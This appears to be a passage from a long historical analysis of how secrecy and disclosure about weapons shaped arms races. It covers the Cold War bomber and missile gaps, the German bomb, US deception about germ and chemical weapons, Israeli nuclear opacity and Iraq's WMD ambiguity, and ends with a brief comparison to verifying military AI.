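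Weapons of this kind are fairly safe to reveal, because knowing that a missile exists does not let a rival stop it, and a new defence could take many years to build. The speech also took place in peacetime, when Green and Long think disclosure is most useful.

But an animation does not prove that a weapon works. Mahnken warns that the United States and its allies could waste money countering Russian and Chinese weapons that are "too good to be true". Exaggerated displays can also provoke a build-up, as Soviet boasts about missiles did when Americans feared a "missile gap". The speech shows that a government chose display over secrecy, but not that this made its rivals more cautious.

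Mahnken says China long hid new capabilities to avoid a concerted response from other countries, but began to show more of them at parades in 2015 and 2019. It continued to do so in Beijing in 2025. He thinks China revealed the DF-21D anti-ship missile gradually enough to create doubt without provoking a strong Western response. If he is right, the pace of disclosure may affect how quickly rivals arm.

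### What the historical record leaves out

Historians can study only the Cold War secrets that have become public. Tacit Blue, an American stealth aircraft designed to watch the battlefield, flew 135 missions between 1982 and 1985, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge the programme until 1996. Other programmes may still be secret. Budiansky (2010) argues in *What's the Use of Cryptologic History?* that continued secrecy about Cold War signals intelligence makes a full and accurate history of the period impossible for now.

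The missing evidence could support either side of the argument. If Soviet leaders suspected that the United States had a secret weapon, they might have avoided a confrontation or started an expensive programme. Jensen and his co-authors cite the uneven record as a reason for using a formal model instead of relying on historical cases.

Soviet motives are also difficult to establish. Mihalka's *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* notes that little direct material had appeared on the Soviet Union's strategic objectives, so analysts had to infer them from its statements, actions and preparations. When the US arms control agency wanted to know how the Soviets viewed American submarine-hunting, Herrick, Lembo and Hainline's *Soviet Perceptions of U.S. Antisubmarine Warfare Capabilities* had to rely on content analysis, the systematic study of the content of texts. Even if a rival's spending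 rises soon after a new weapon appears, the cause could be fear of the weapon, pressure from the rival's own generals or a plan it had already adopted.

Some of the evidence about deception comes from people who took part in it. Green and Long's account of the campaign to mislead the Soviets about stealth relies partly on one of its chief architects at the CIA. Former officials can describe what they wanted the Soviets to believe, but they may not know whether the Soviets believed it, and they have an interest in presenting their work as a success. Mahnken uses only open sources for his account of secret programmes and says he makes no judgement about whether those sources are accurate.

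## Cases in which secrecy led rivals to overestimate

Governments have armed against rival weapons that were far fewer than they feared or did not exist. During the Second World War, the Allies raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which was nowhere near having one. Between 1955 and 1961, Americans worried about large Soviet bomber and missile forces that did not exist. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its germ weapons programme while wrongly telling its scientists that the United States still had one. Critics can cite all three cases as evidence that secrecy speeds up arming, but each government also had other reasons to arm.

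### The bomber gap

At its 1955 Aviation Day display, the Soviet Union flew its new heavy bomber, the Bison, around the reviewing stand in different formations. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, about ten aircraft gave the impression of at least 20. Analysts assumed that other Bisons were out of service and reasoned that the Soviet Union might have up to 40, although it had probably built only those ten.

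In 1954, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956, they expected it to have 400 Bisons and 300 of another heavy bomber, the Bear, by the same date. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service. It was apparently never satisfied with the Bison, and by the late 1950s it had decided to concentrate on missiles.

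The air display only partly explains the forecast of 700 bombers. In the 1956 estimate, the analysts wrote that their evidence was incomplete and sometimes fragmentary, so they relied partly on what they thought Soviet leaders would want. They assumed that Moscow would insist on being able to attack American nuclear forces and would have to depend mainly on aircraft until its missiles were ready. They were also estimating the "probable maximum scale of attack", a form of worst-case planning. But they warned that the Soviet Union might choose missiles instead.

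In 1956, Congress gave the US Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. The United States eventually built almost 750 B-52 heavy bombers and more than 2,000 smaller B-47s, but fear of a bomber gap cannot explain most of them, because the B-47 was already in service and the B-52 in production before the 1955 display. Arms Control Wonk (2012) points out that in January 1948 a presidential commission had called for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable. Soviet secrecy and showmanship strengthened a case that supporters of air power were already making.

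In July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. This evidence helped the White House refuse Air Force requests for still more B-52s. But the flights were secret, so when the CIA lowered its figures that November, it could not tell Congress why. Some members suspected that the White House had ordered the reduction to save money, so keeping the flights secret helped prolong the American fear that Soviet secrecy had helped create.

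### The missile gap

By 1958, forecasts of Soviet bombers were fairly accurate, but Americans had begun to worry about missiles. In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used a rocket of the same type to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief that many more missiles would follow. In November 1959, he told journalists that one factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year.

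The table shows how American estimates changed. The encyclopaedia article *Missile gap* gives the first two.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 missiles possible in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers already in service |
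| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers already in service |

The Soviet Union probably had only about four ICBMs in service in September 1961. The largest forecast of that force, made in August 1958, estimated what Soviet industry could build rather than what Moscow had decided to build. Analysts had little other evidence. A *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the U.S. State Department counted at least four and possibly six long-range Soviet test firings since August 1957. In another *National Intelligence Estimate* from the same collection, dated 1960, analysts said they had no direct evidence of the production rate and could not positively identify any operational launch site.

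They filled this gap partly by working out how many missiles Soviet planners would need to attack American nuclear forces. In its February estimate, the CIA (1960) expected Soviet planners to make conservative assumptions in such a vital calculation. The agency was therefore preparing for a cautious enemy that would build more missiles than it strictly needed.

The armed services read the same scarce evidence differently. In June 1961, when the main estimate was 50–100 launchers, Air Force intelligence believed there were at least 120, while Army and Navy intelligence believed there were only a few. The Air Force wanted money for bombers and missiles, and the other two services competed with it for funds. Secrecy made all these views possible, but it does not explain why each service held the one that suited its budget. John F. Kennedy also had a political reason to emphasise the missile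 gap, which he used against the Eisenhower administration in the 1960 presidential campaign.

#### What satellite photographs changed

The United States recovered its first film from a Corona spy satellite in August 1960. Over the next year, satellites photographed much of the Soviet territory where analysts had suspected hidden launch sites, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the West, reported that the missile force was small. In September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, published by the U.S. State Department, attributed a "sharp downward revision" in the estimate of Soviet ICBMs to new information. The same information supported the existing estimate of medium-range missiles.

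The American build-up continued. In March 1961, Kennedy had asked Congress to speed up the Polaris submarine-launched missile programme and to expand production capacity for the land-based Minuteman. After the September estimate, his aide Carl Kaysen questioned the size of the planned missile force because officials had based it on an exaggerated intelligence estimate, and he worried that it might encourage a Soviet build-up. According to Weapons and Warfare, his argument had limited effect, and a meeting that November set the number of ICBMs at 1,200. The United States eventually deployed 1,054.

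Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He defended the decision as insurance against what the Soviet Union could have built. In his 1980 book *Politics and Force Levels*, the political scientist Desmond Ball argued instead that the numbers owed more to Kennedy's campaign promises and to bargaining with the Air Force and Congress than to intelligence about the Soviet Union. The timing supports Ball, because officials chose the figure of 1,200 after learning that the gap did not exist.

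McNamara's explanation fits the decisions of early 1961 better, when officials were still unsure. By November, factories, budgets and promises had made it harder to go back, so information that could have prevented a decision in 1958 might not have been enough to reverse it.

#### Whether Soviet openness would have helped

If Khrushchev had published his true missile numbers in 1959, he would have removed the best argument for a crash programme in the United States, but he would also have revealed that the Soviet Union was very weak. During the Berlin crisis of September 1961, Kaysen helped to draft a plan for a limited surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces, which was conceivable because there were so few of them. Kennedy did not adopt the plan, but it shows why Soviet leaders might have thought honesty was dangerous. In July 1955, they had rejected Eisenhower's proposal that the two countries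 let each other photograph their territory from the air, which Khrushchev regarded as spying.

In October 1961, a senior Pentagon official exposed the Soviet bluff by announcing publicly that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. Many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba the following year partly to make up for this weakness. If so, the disclosure reduced the risk that the United States would arm faster against an imaginary force, but it also helped raise the risk of war. That danger came partly from the earlier deception, since Khrushchev had based his diplomacy on a force he did not have.

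American openness did not prevent a Soviet build-up. In their February 1960 estimate, CIA analysts assumed that Soviet planners could learn a good deal about American programmes from public sources. Those programmes were large, so accurate information about them was not reassuring. A March 1963 *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the U.S. State Department, reported no evidence that the Soviet Union was trying to match the United States in intercontinental weapons, but predicted that it would not accept inferiority. The Soviet Union then built ICBMs very rapidly in the late 1960s.

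Faced with Soviet secrecy, American analysts sometimes underestimated too. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that their forecasts of Soviet missile deployments had been too low during much of the 1960s. Later forecasts were too high again. Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* cites a 1989 CIA review which found that every major assessment from 1974 to 1986 had substantially overestimated Soviet plans to modernise and expand nuclear forces. Analysts had based their forecasts on the rapid build-up of the late 1960s. When the evidence was poor, their recent experience seems to have influenced whether they guessed too high or too low.

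### The German atomic bomb

Two German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Germany also had the physicist Werner Heisenberg and a strong chemical industry. In 1942, some leaders of the American bomb project feared that the Germans were ahead.

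In fact, the German army concluded early that year that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, continued to support the research on a modest scale, whereas the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. American scientists achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, but the Germans never did. Their last attempt, in a cave at Haigerloch in early 1945, fell short.

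By early 1944, British intelligence had come to doubt that Germany was working on an atomic bomb on a large scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not rely on that judgement. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found stronger evidence in Strasbourg, where a leading German physicist's papers indicated that the German project was still at an early stage.

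The discovery did not slow the Manhattan Project. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he had joined in response to the German threat, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. By then, the government wanted to end the war with Japan and justify the project's enormous cost, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. Rotblat recalled Groves saying in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

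Fear of Germany therefore helped to start the project but was not needed to keep it going, and even its role at the start is easy to exaggerate. In 1941, British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to affect the war, which helped to persuade the US government to expand its effort greatly. A government at war might have wanted such a weapon even if it had known that its enemy was not building one. Einstein's later statement that he would have done nothing shows that fear motivated him, but he had no say in the decisions that created the Manhattan Project.

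Germany had no reason to reassure the Allies, and if it had announced that the work had stalled, they would probably have thought it was a trick. They could have learned the truth earlier only through better spying.

American secrecy had the opposite effect on German scientists, who assumed that they were ahead. In August 1945, the British were holding Heisenberg and nine colleagues at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recording their conversations. When news of Hiroshima arrived, some of the Germans at first refused to believe it. Because they had known so little about the American project, they had no evidence they could use to urge their government to catch up.

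### False reports about chemical and biological weapons

In the bomber and missile cases, the Soviet Union exaggerated its own forces. American intelligence fed the Soviet Union false reports of American progress on chemical and biological weapons, and later planned to do the same with missile defence. In 1959, the FBI arranged for a US Army sergeant named Cassidy to meet a Soviet naval attaché. Cassidy worked as a double agent for the next two decades, passing on material that suggested the United States had a large chemical weapons programme. The operation was also meant to draw Soviet chemists into fruitless research.

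American intelligence ran a similar deception about germ weapons. Slides from a presentation at CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, outline what the weapons expert Milton Leitenberg learned about it. From about 1965, American intelligence used Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the United States, and other channels to mislead Moscow about which germs the United States had chosen as weapons. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, the deceivers added the claim that the United States had secretly kept an offensive programme.

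The operation lasted until mid-1971, when the FBI described it to a group at the State Department. Someone there alerted the National Security Council, and the government ended the operation. Leitenberg could not find out whether anyone sent the Soviets a final message to correct the false story.

#### Garthoff's claim

Garthoff (2000), a historian and former CIA analyst, argued in *Polyakov's Run* that the deception had encouraged the Soviet Union to intensify its own work. He thought it might also have encouraged Moscow to violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, by persuading Soviet leaders that the Americans were cheating.

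The timing is consistent with this, since according to CISSM the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months after the deception ended. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas thought Soviet officials had at least increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, an account by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the two called the American operation "a horrendous mistake" but also thought it might only have reinforced something the Soviets already believed.

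Garthoff found a reference in an index to a top-secret decree of August 1967 that suggests earlier Soviet alarm. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) quotes his account, in which the decree reviewed evidence of a successful American chemical and biological programme and called for matching preparations. Garthoff could not obtain the decree itself. It is also weak evidence that the deception caused the alarm, because the United States did have an extensive programme in 1967.

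Leitenberg's own research provides the best evidence against Garthoff's claim. He found no mention of the false reports in the available Politburo papers, in any version of the scientists' memorandum that led to the 1971 decision, or in accounts of the decision. None of the former Soviet insiders he consulted had heard of the reports. This does not disprove the claim, because the most important Soviet records are still secret and very few people took part in the decision, but the case for a decisive effect now depends mainly on timing.

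#### Other reasons for the Soviet expansion

Zilinskas gives much of the credit for the expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. According to one story, he said that the Central Committee would not fund ten new drugs but would give full support to one weapon. He allied himself with Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of germ weapons, whose programme was in danger because some officers considered it useless compared with nuclear weapons.

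The two men needed an American threat, and Soviet military intelligence habitually exaggerated American capabilities to help the armed forces win funds. Double agents may have added to the alarming reports, but Soviet officials already had reasons to want them. KGB officers told scientists in the institutes that the Americans were working on germ weapons, but never showed them evidence. In 1990, almost 20 years after the deception ended, a senior official was still telling Mikhail Gorbachev that the United States had such a programme.

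Soviet leaders may also have treated the treaty as a chance to gain a monopoly on biological weapons, according to an article in The New York Review of Books. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that large military programmes would continue during the period of better relations with the West. Some former weapons scientists thought the intended target was China. Its huge army worried Moscow after the border fighting of 1969, and a truthful American report would not have eased that fear.

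#### Openness that failed to reassure

The United States tried openness as well as deception. It let American and foreign journalists watch the destruction of its germ weapons, and in August 1972 it showed a Soviet delegation one of its former laboratories. The Soviet health minister complained that the visit had been superficial. The building's conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, so the visitors saw it much as the Army had left it. But an empty laboratory did not rule out that the work had moved elsewhere, and Soviet officials said it had gone to universities and private companies.

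By then, the deception had given them a reason to distrust a true statement. The harm may have lasted longer than the operation, because a government that has planted false evidence of a secret programme cannot easily prove that it has none. A wider tour might not have changed the outcome either, since the men promoting the Soviet programme had careers and budgets at stake, and the treaty's final text contained no inspections that could have exposed them.

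Earlier American openness had even encouraged the Soviet programme. Theodor Rosebury, who had worked on germ warfare for the US Army, published an article and a book about it in the late 1940s. Some former Soviet scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that these publications were the main reason Moscow strengthened its programme in the 1950s. Later unclassified American publications included designs for small germ bombs, and Soviet engineers appear to have copied one almost directly. In 1970, an American military journal printed a doctor's article about weapons that might affect only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would normally have had official approval, so Soviet readers could easily have mistaken the doctor's speculation for government policy.

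The United States did not restart its own germ weapons programme in response to the Soviet one, whose scale it did not understand until a Soviet institute director defected in 1989. Uncertainty had more effect with chemical weapons, which both sides were known to have. Zilinskas says that Soviet deception left senior American officials very worried about Soviet superiority. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, expected the Soviet Union to use chemical weapons in a war even if NATO did not. After the Cold War, a Soviet general described chemical weapons as a secondary weapon, kept only for retaliation.

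The Americans were right that the Soviet stockpile of chemical weapons was large but may have been wrong about its intended use. In 1987, the United States resumed production of its own chemical weapons after an 18-year pause, partly because it feared Soviet plans and partly because its existing stockpile was ageing.

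## States that kept rivals guessing on purpose: Israel and Iraq

Israel and Iraq are the two best-documented cases of states leaving rivals in doubt about weapons of mass destruction (WMD), which are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Israel has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s but has never officially confirmed it, and it has kept its arsenal and American support. Iraq had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons left by the mid-1990s, but its leader, Saddam Hussein, never convinced other governments of that. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons it did not have.

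### Israel's promise not to "introduce" nuclear weapons

Since the 1960s, Israeli governments have said that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In November 1968, during talks about selling Israel F-4 Phantom jets, Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, pressed Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, to explain what "introduce" meant. Rabin argued that a state had not introduced a weapon if it had neither tested nor announced it. Warnke wanted Israel to promise not to possess nuclear weapons.

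According to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), a collection of declassified American records, Israel had a nuclear device by 1967. A 2014 release by the National Security Archive shows that early in 1969 Warnke called Israel's nuclear programme "the single most dangerous phenomenon" in the region. Joseph Sisco, an assistant secretary of state, did not believe Israel's assurances and feared a regional arms race, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nixon papers show US alarm over Israel's nuclear program*.

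Most of President Nixon's senior officials wanted to hold back the Phantoms to put pressure on Israel, but he refused. In July 1969, two of those officials asked Rabin what "non-introduction" meant, whether Israel would sign the new Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and what it planned to do about missiles. He gave no answers. On 26 September, Nixon met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir. No written record of their conversation is available, but later documents suggest that she promised not to test, declare or otherwise reveal a weapon, and that Nixon agreed to stop pressing her.

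In October, Rabin said that Israel would not become a nuclear power and would not deploy strategic missiles until 1972. The following February, he told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that Israel did not intend to sign the treaty. The White House then ended its secret annual visits to the Israeli reactor at Dimona, losing little information. The American team that went in July 1969 had reported that its hosts restricted it too much for a full examination, and some members thought their own government did not want a real inspection.

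### Why opacity suited both governments

*Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) reconstructs the American side of this bargain. Avner Cohen, a historian of the Israeli programme, sees opacity as a policy the two governments maintained together. Israel got a weapon of last resort without a public break with its main arms supplier. Washington avoided a confrontation it did not expect to win, and could still tell other countries that it opposed the spread of nuclear weapons.

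Kissinger wanted something he could put on record and was content with a private assurance that Israel was a "non-nuclear weapons State", which he said would give the administration a reason to relax its pressure. The Washington Times (2009) reported that he estimated in a July 1969 memorandum that Israel would probably have 24 to 30 French missiles by the end of 1970, ten of them with nuclear warheads. He suggested that the minimum American aim might be to keep Israel's possession of nuclear weapons from becoming an established international fact.

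The State Department followed the same reasoning in 1975, when a congressman asked what it knew about Israel's nuclear weapons. American intelligence was convinced that Israel had the bomb, but officials wanted to answer equivocally. They feared that a leaked admission "would have the effect of fact" and do political damage in the Middle East and among America's allies. An Arab government that privately believed Israel had the bomb could avoid responding as long as nobody had confirmed it. If Washington confirmed it, that government's public might demand a matching weapon.

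Israel withheld acknowledgement of its nuclear weapons more than information about them. By 1970, American newspapers had reported that Washington assumed Israel had the bomb or its parts, and in 1986 the technician Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Dimona. Since then, outsiders have been unsure mainly about the size of the arsenal. Israel's rivals fear a weapon they are fairly sure exists, so its experience only weakly supports the "black curtain" argument.

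### Whether it deterred attacks on Israel

Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces on 6 October 1973, so Israel's suspected nuclear arsenal did not prevent a major war, but it may have limited one. Both states attacked territory that Israel had occupied in 1967 and did not try to invade Israel itself. However, Egypt also had a conventional military reason to stop early. Its anti-aircraft missiles protected only a strip of land beyond the Suez Canal, and its tanks suffered heavy losses when they advanced past that strip on 14 October. Egypt's restraint therefore does not show whether its generals feared a nuclear bomb or Israel's air force.

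The evidence from 1991 is better, because investigators later captured Iraqi records. During the Gulf War, Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel, all with conventional warheads, although it had chemical and biological ones. *Regime Strategic Intent*, by Duelfer's Iraq Survey Group (2004), includes the transcript of a meeting recorded that January, in which Saddam ordered his commanders to have germ and chemical weapons ready for use against Riyadh, Jeddah and "all the Israeli cities". Iraq later told UN inspectors that it had deployed 75 special missile warheads, to be fired only if Baghdad came under nuclear attack.

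Saddam therefore had the weapons and had chosen the targets, but did not use them. Fear of Israeli nuclear retaliation is a plausible explanation, but the United States had also threatened him. In FBI interviews released in the National Security Archive's *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (2009), he recalled the American secretary of state warning that Iraq would be taken "back to the pre-industrial stage" if it did not meet American conditions. The American-led coalition also never marched on Baghdad, so the situation in which he was most likely to use the weapons never arose.

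He did take personal responsibility for ordering the conventional missile attacks. Iran also fired large numbers of missiles at Israel twice in 2024. Israel's arsenal may prevent other kinds of attack, but it has not prevented conventional ones, including attacks on Israeli cities.

Kissinger warned Nixon that the Israelis were probably more likely than almost anyone else to use nuclear weapons because their survival was in real danger, according to History News Network's *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons*. This alarmed Kissinger as an ally. It is also why an enemy threatening Israel's existence would take even an unspoken threat seriously, while an enemy with a smaller aim has less reason to.

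### Whether it slowed other countries' programmes

Egypt is the best example of restraint. President Nasser threatened preventive war in the 1960s if Israel built a bomb, but Egypt never built one. It signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1981. Israel's silence made this restraint easier to defend at home, but so did Egypt's shortage of money, its dependence on foreign suppliers and, from 1979, its peace treaty with Israel. It is therefore hard to say how much the silence contributed.

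Syria built a large chemical arsenal, which many analysts saw as a counterweight to Israel's nuclear weapons. It later built a secret reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. Iran's nuclear programme began under the Shah and revived during its 1980–88 war with Iraq, which was attacking Iranian troops with chemical weapons. Israel became Iran's declared enemy after the 1979 revolution, but at the time Iraq was a much more pressing reason to want a bomb.

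The people who ran Iraq's programmes told Duelfer's team that Iran was the main motive for having WMD and Israel a secondary one. Saddam often spoke of restoring a "strategic balance" between the Arabs and Israel, and one former official said that Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981 had spurred him to build up his forces. But he sped up nuclear research late in the war with Iran because he was worried about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran and Iraq were therefore each arming partly against the other's hidden work, which is a clearer example of secrecy speeding up arming than anything in the Israeli record.

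None of this evidence separates the effect of Israel's silence from the effect of its bomb. The fair comparison would be with an Israel that had tested a weapon in 1970 and announced it. Egypt would probably have found an announced test harder to ignore, which is the best argument that Israel's silence slowed arming.

### How Iraq disarmed without proving it

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its WMD before it could freely export oil again. Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without UN inspectors present. Saddam later told the FBI that doing this without inspectors had been a mistake, since it left him unable to prove that he had destroyed the weapons.

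Saddam also kept hiding part of what remained. Iraq invented an elaborate cover story for its main germ weapons plant and admitted to the programme only in 1995, around the time that Husayn Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and former weapons chief, defected. UN inspectors supervised the destruction of the remaining facilities in 1996. By then, Iraq was disarmed in most respects that mattered, but inspectors had learned not to believe its declarations.

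Saddam believed that chemical attacks had stopped Iran's larger army in the 1980s and that fear of his WMD had kept the coalition out of Baghdad in 1991. According to Duelfer's team, he also thought that the UN's failure to reach a firm conclusion about his weapons "gave pause to Iran". He compared inspection to a warrior's blow to the wrist, which can disable a strong arm, because an enemy that learned where Iraq was weak would need less force to defeat it.

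In a speech in June 2000, Saddam said Iraq could not be expected to give up its rifle and live with a sword while its neighbour had a rifle. The BBC's *Saddam Says Iraq Ready to Destroy Weapons* (2000) reported this as an offer to disarm if other countries did the same. George Piro, the FBI agent who interviewed Saddam in 2004, asked him what he had meant. According to Tenet and Harlow's *At the Center of the Storm*, the memoir of the CIA director at the time, Saddam answered that he had been addressing both the Security Council and Iran. Piro's notes, quoted in Reuters' *FBI says Saddam's weapons bluff aimed at Iran*, add that Saddam worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out.

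### How deliberate the doubt was

*Saddam's Delusions* (Woods, Lacey and Murray, 2006) draws on a Pentagon study of captured records and interviews with Iraqi leaders. It reports that Saddam told his ruling council that Iraq had no WMD but refused to remove all doubt about it. The source is Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as "Chemical Ali", who said Saddam feared that Israel would attack if the doubt were removed. On this account the ambiguity was aimed at Israel, whereas Saddam's interviews with Piro suggest it was aimed at Iran. Al-Majid is also a poor witness. Duelfer's team complained that he talked colourfully and at length but told them nothing substantial.

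The rest of the evidence has similar problems. An Iraqi general called the policy "deterrence by doubt", and War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* traces how his phrase and Piro's interviews with Saddam helped establish the idea. But the general, Saddam and most of the other witnesses spoke after Iraq's defeat, many of them from prison and facing trial. A defeated leader might prefer to describe his behaviour as a clever bluff. Nobody found a written plan for the bluff, and the officials Duelfer's team interviewed said Saddam never spoke openly of one.

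Saddam also had a personal reason to keep inspectors out. The organisations that hid weapons documents also guarded his life, so an inspector who learned how the documents were hidden would also learn how he was protected. He feared assassination so much that he had a laboratory test his food and built many palaces partly to conceal where he was. American intelligence agencies did use the UN inspections to spy on Iraq in the 1990s, so he had good reason to obstruct them even if he had no interest in misleading Iran.

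Saddam may not have ordered all of the obstruction. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leaders had pervasive trouble getting subordinates to carry out their wishes, but Duelfer's team described Iraq's strategy as Saddam's alone. Both accounts can be right if he set the aims and frightened officials guessed at what he wanted. The evidence that he feared looking weak is strong, since it comes from several witnesses and fits his earlier conduct, but there is much weaker support for the claim that he ran a deliberate campaign to create doubt until 2003.

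It is also unclear whether the doubt deterred Iran. Iran did not invade, but Iraqi leaders thought Iran's army was unready and saw Iran as a long-term danger. In April 2001, Iran fired more than 60 missiles at an Iranian opposition group based in Iraq, which suggests that it was not very frightened. The argument that deterrence worked rests on Saddam's opinion of what Iran was thinking, which Iranian records could easily contradict.

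### How the doubt contributed to the invasion

Senior Iraqi officers were also unsure whether their country had WMD until late 2002, according to RFE/RL. An officer recruited by a foreign intelligence service could therefore have sincerely reported weapons that did not exist.

According to Time's summary of the CIA's review of its mistakes, the agency believed Saddam was still lying about having WMD because he had lied about it before. The review, released by the National Security Archive, faulted analysts for failing to consider how events looked to "a paranoid dictatorship". They tended to treat Iraqi obstruction as evidence of weapons, though it could also have come from fear, pride or confusion.

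By 2002, even Iraq's cooperation could look suspicious. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations about an intercepted message in which one Iraqi commander told another to remove references to "nerve agents", and presented it as proof of concealment. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* reports that the Pentagon study concluded he and the intelligence agencies had misread the order. Iraq was trying to get rid of leftovers from its old programmes so that inspectors would find nothing wrong.

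Scholars disagree about how much the suspected weapons mattered to the decision for war. Stieb divides them into two schools in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023). One holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraq's WMD and its links to terrorists. The other holds that the administration wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second school is right, doubt about Iraq's weapons was more a justification for the war than a motive. The doubt would still have mattered, because President Bush would have found an invasion much harder to defend if inspectors had certified years earlier that Iraq was disarmed.

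Debs and Monteiro belong to the first school. They explain the invasion with their model of hidden arming, in which a state attacks to stop a programme it only suspects. They argue that Washington expected a nuclear-armed Iraq to be immune from attack and a war in 2003 to bring relatively small losses. A critic on the academic blog Duck of Minerva objected that there was no uncertainty to model, because everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing WMD.

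The objection identifies a danger of secrecy that the model leaves out. In the model, better information leads a rival to start fewer mistaken wars. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no active programme by the time of the invasion, but American leaders took this to mean that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. After years of Iraqi deception, new evidence did little to reassure a government that had already made up its mind.

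### One signal and several audiences

Saddam needed the Security Council to believe that he had disarmed and Iran to suspect that he had not. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Iran would hold back if it saw at least a 20% chance that Iraq had chemical weapons, while the United States would invade if it saw more than a 50% chance. If both countries make the same estimate, Iraq is safe as long as that estimate is between 20% and 50%. If the American threshold then falls to 10%, any estimate high enough to deter Iran would also lead the United States to invade.

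Something like this probably happened after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, which made American leaders much less willing to tolerate a risk from Iraq. Duelfer's team found that the Iraqi government did not realise how much American attitudes had changed. As late as the end of 2002, Saddam believed the United States would not invade, because it feared casualties and already had the military presence it wanted in the Gulf. His vice president, Taha Yasin Ramadan, expected a war but failed to persuade him, and admitted he had not tried very hard.

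Israel avoided this trap by giving Washington private assurances, repeating a public formula to everyone else and letting leaks and rumours warn its enemies. Iraq also tried to open a private channel to Washington. Between 1994 and 1998, senior Iraqis repeatedly told the head of the UN inspectors and his deputy that Iraq wanted a dialogue with the United States and could be its "best friend in the region bar none". Saddam complained that the Americans refused to listen. Even if they had listened, he would have had to trust them to keep Iraq's weakness secret from Iran.

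Washington's attitude mattered more than either government's skill. Nixon accepted Israel's evasions even though his own officials found them unconvincing. Saddam might have gained little from complete honesty, because the United States had made clear that it wanted him gone. *Cheater's Dilemma* describes how both further revelations and continued denials kept sanctions in place.

The other difference is that Israel had a real arsenal. If an enemy had assumed the Israeli threat was empty, Israel could have carried it out, whereas Iraq could not have survived having its bluff called. But real chemical weapons might not have saved Saddam either. The coalition that invaded in 2003 expected him to have them and issued its soldiers with protective suits. The suspected chemical arsenal failed to deter the United States, and the fear of a future nuclear one gave it a reason to attack before Iraq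 could build it.

### How far AI resembles either case

Israel and Iraq differed in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference decided the outcome. Israel's nuclear archives remain largely closed, and Egyptian, Syrian and Iranian leaders have disclosed little about what they believed. The cases can still disprove sweeping claims, because doubt about a state's weapons did not always make its enemies cautious, and Israel's opacity did not set off a nuclear arms race with Egypt.

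Israel's bargain with Washington relied on a limit both sides could recognise. A nuclear explosion is hard to hide or mistake for something else, so Nixon would have known if Meir had broken her promise not to test. Military AI has no equivalent event. If a government promised not to be the first to "introduce" AI that could disable a rival's air defences, the rival could not easily tell whether a software update had broken the promise.

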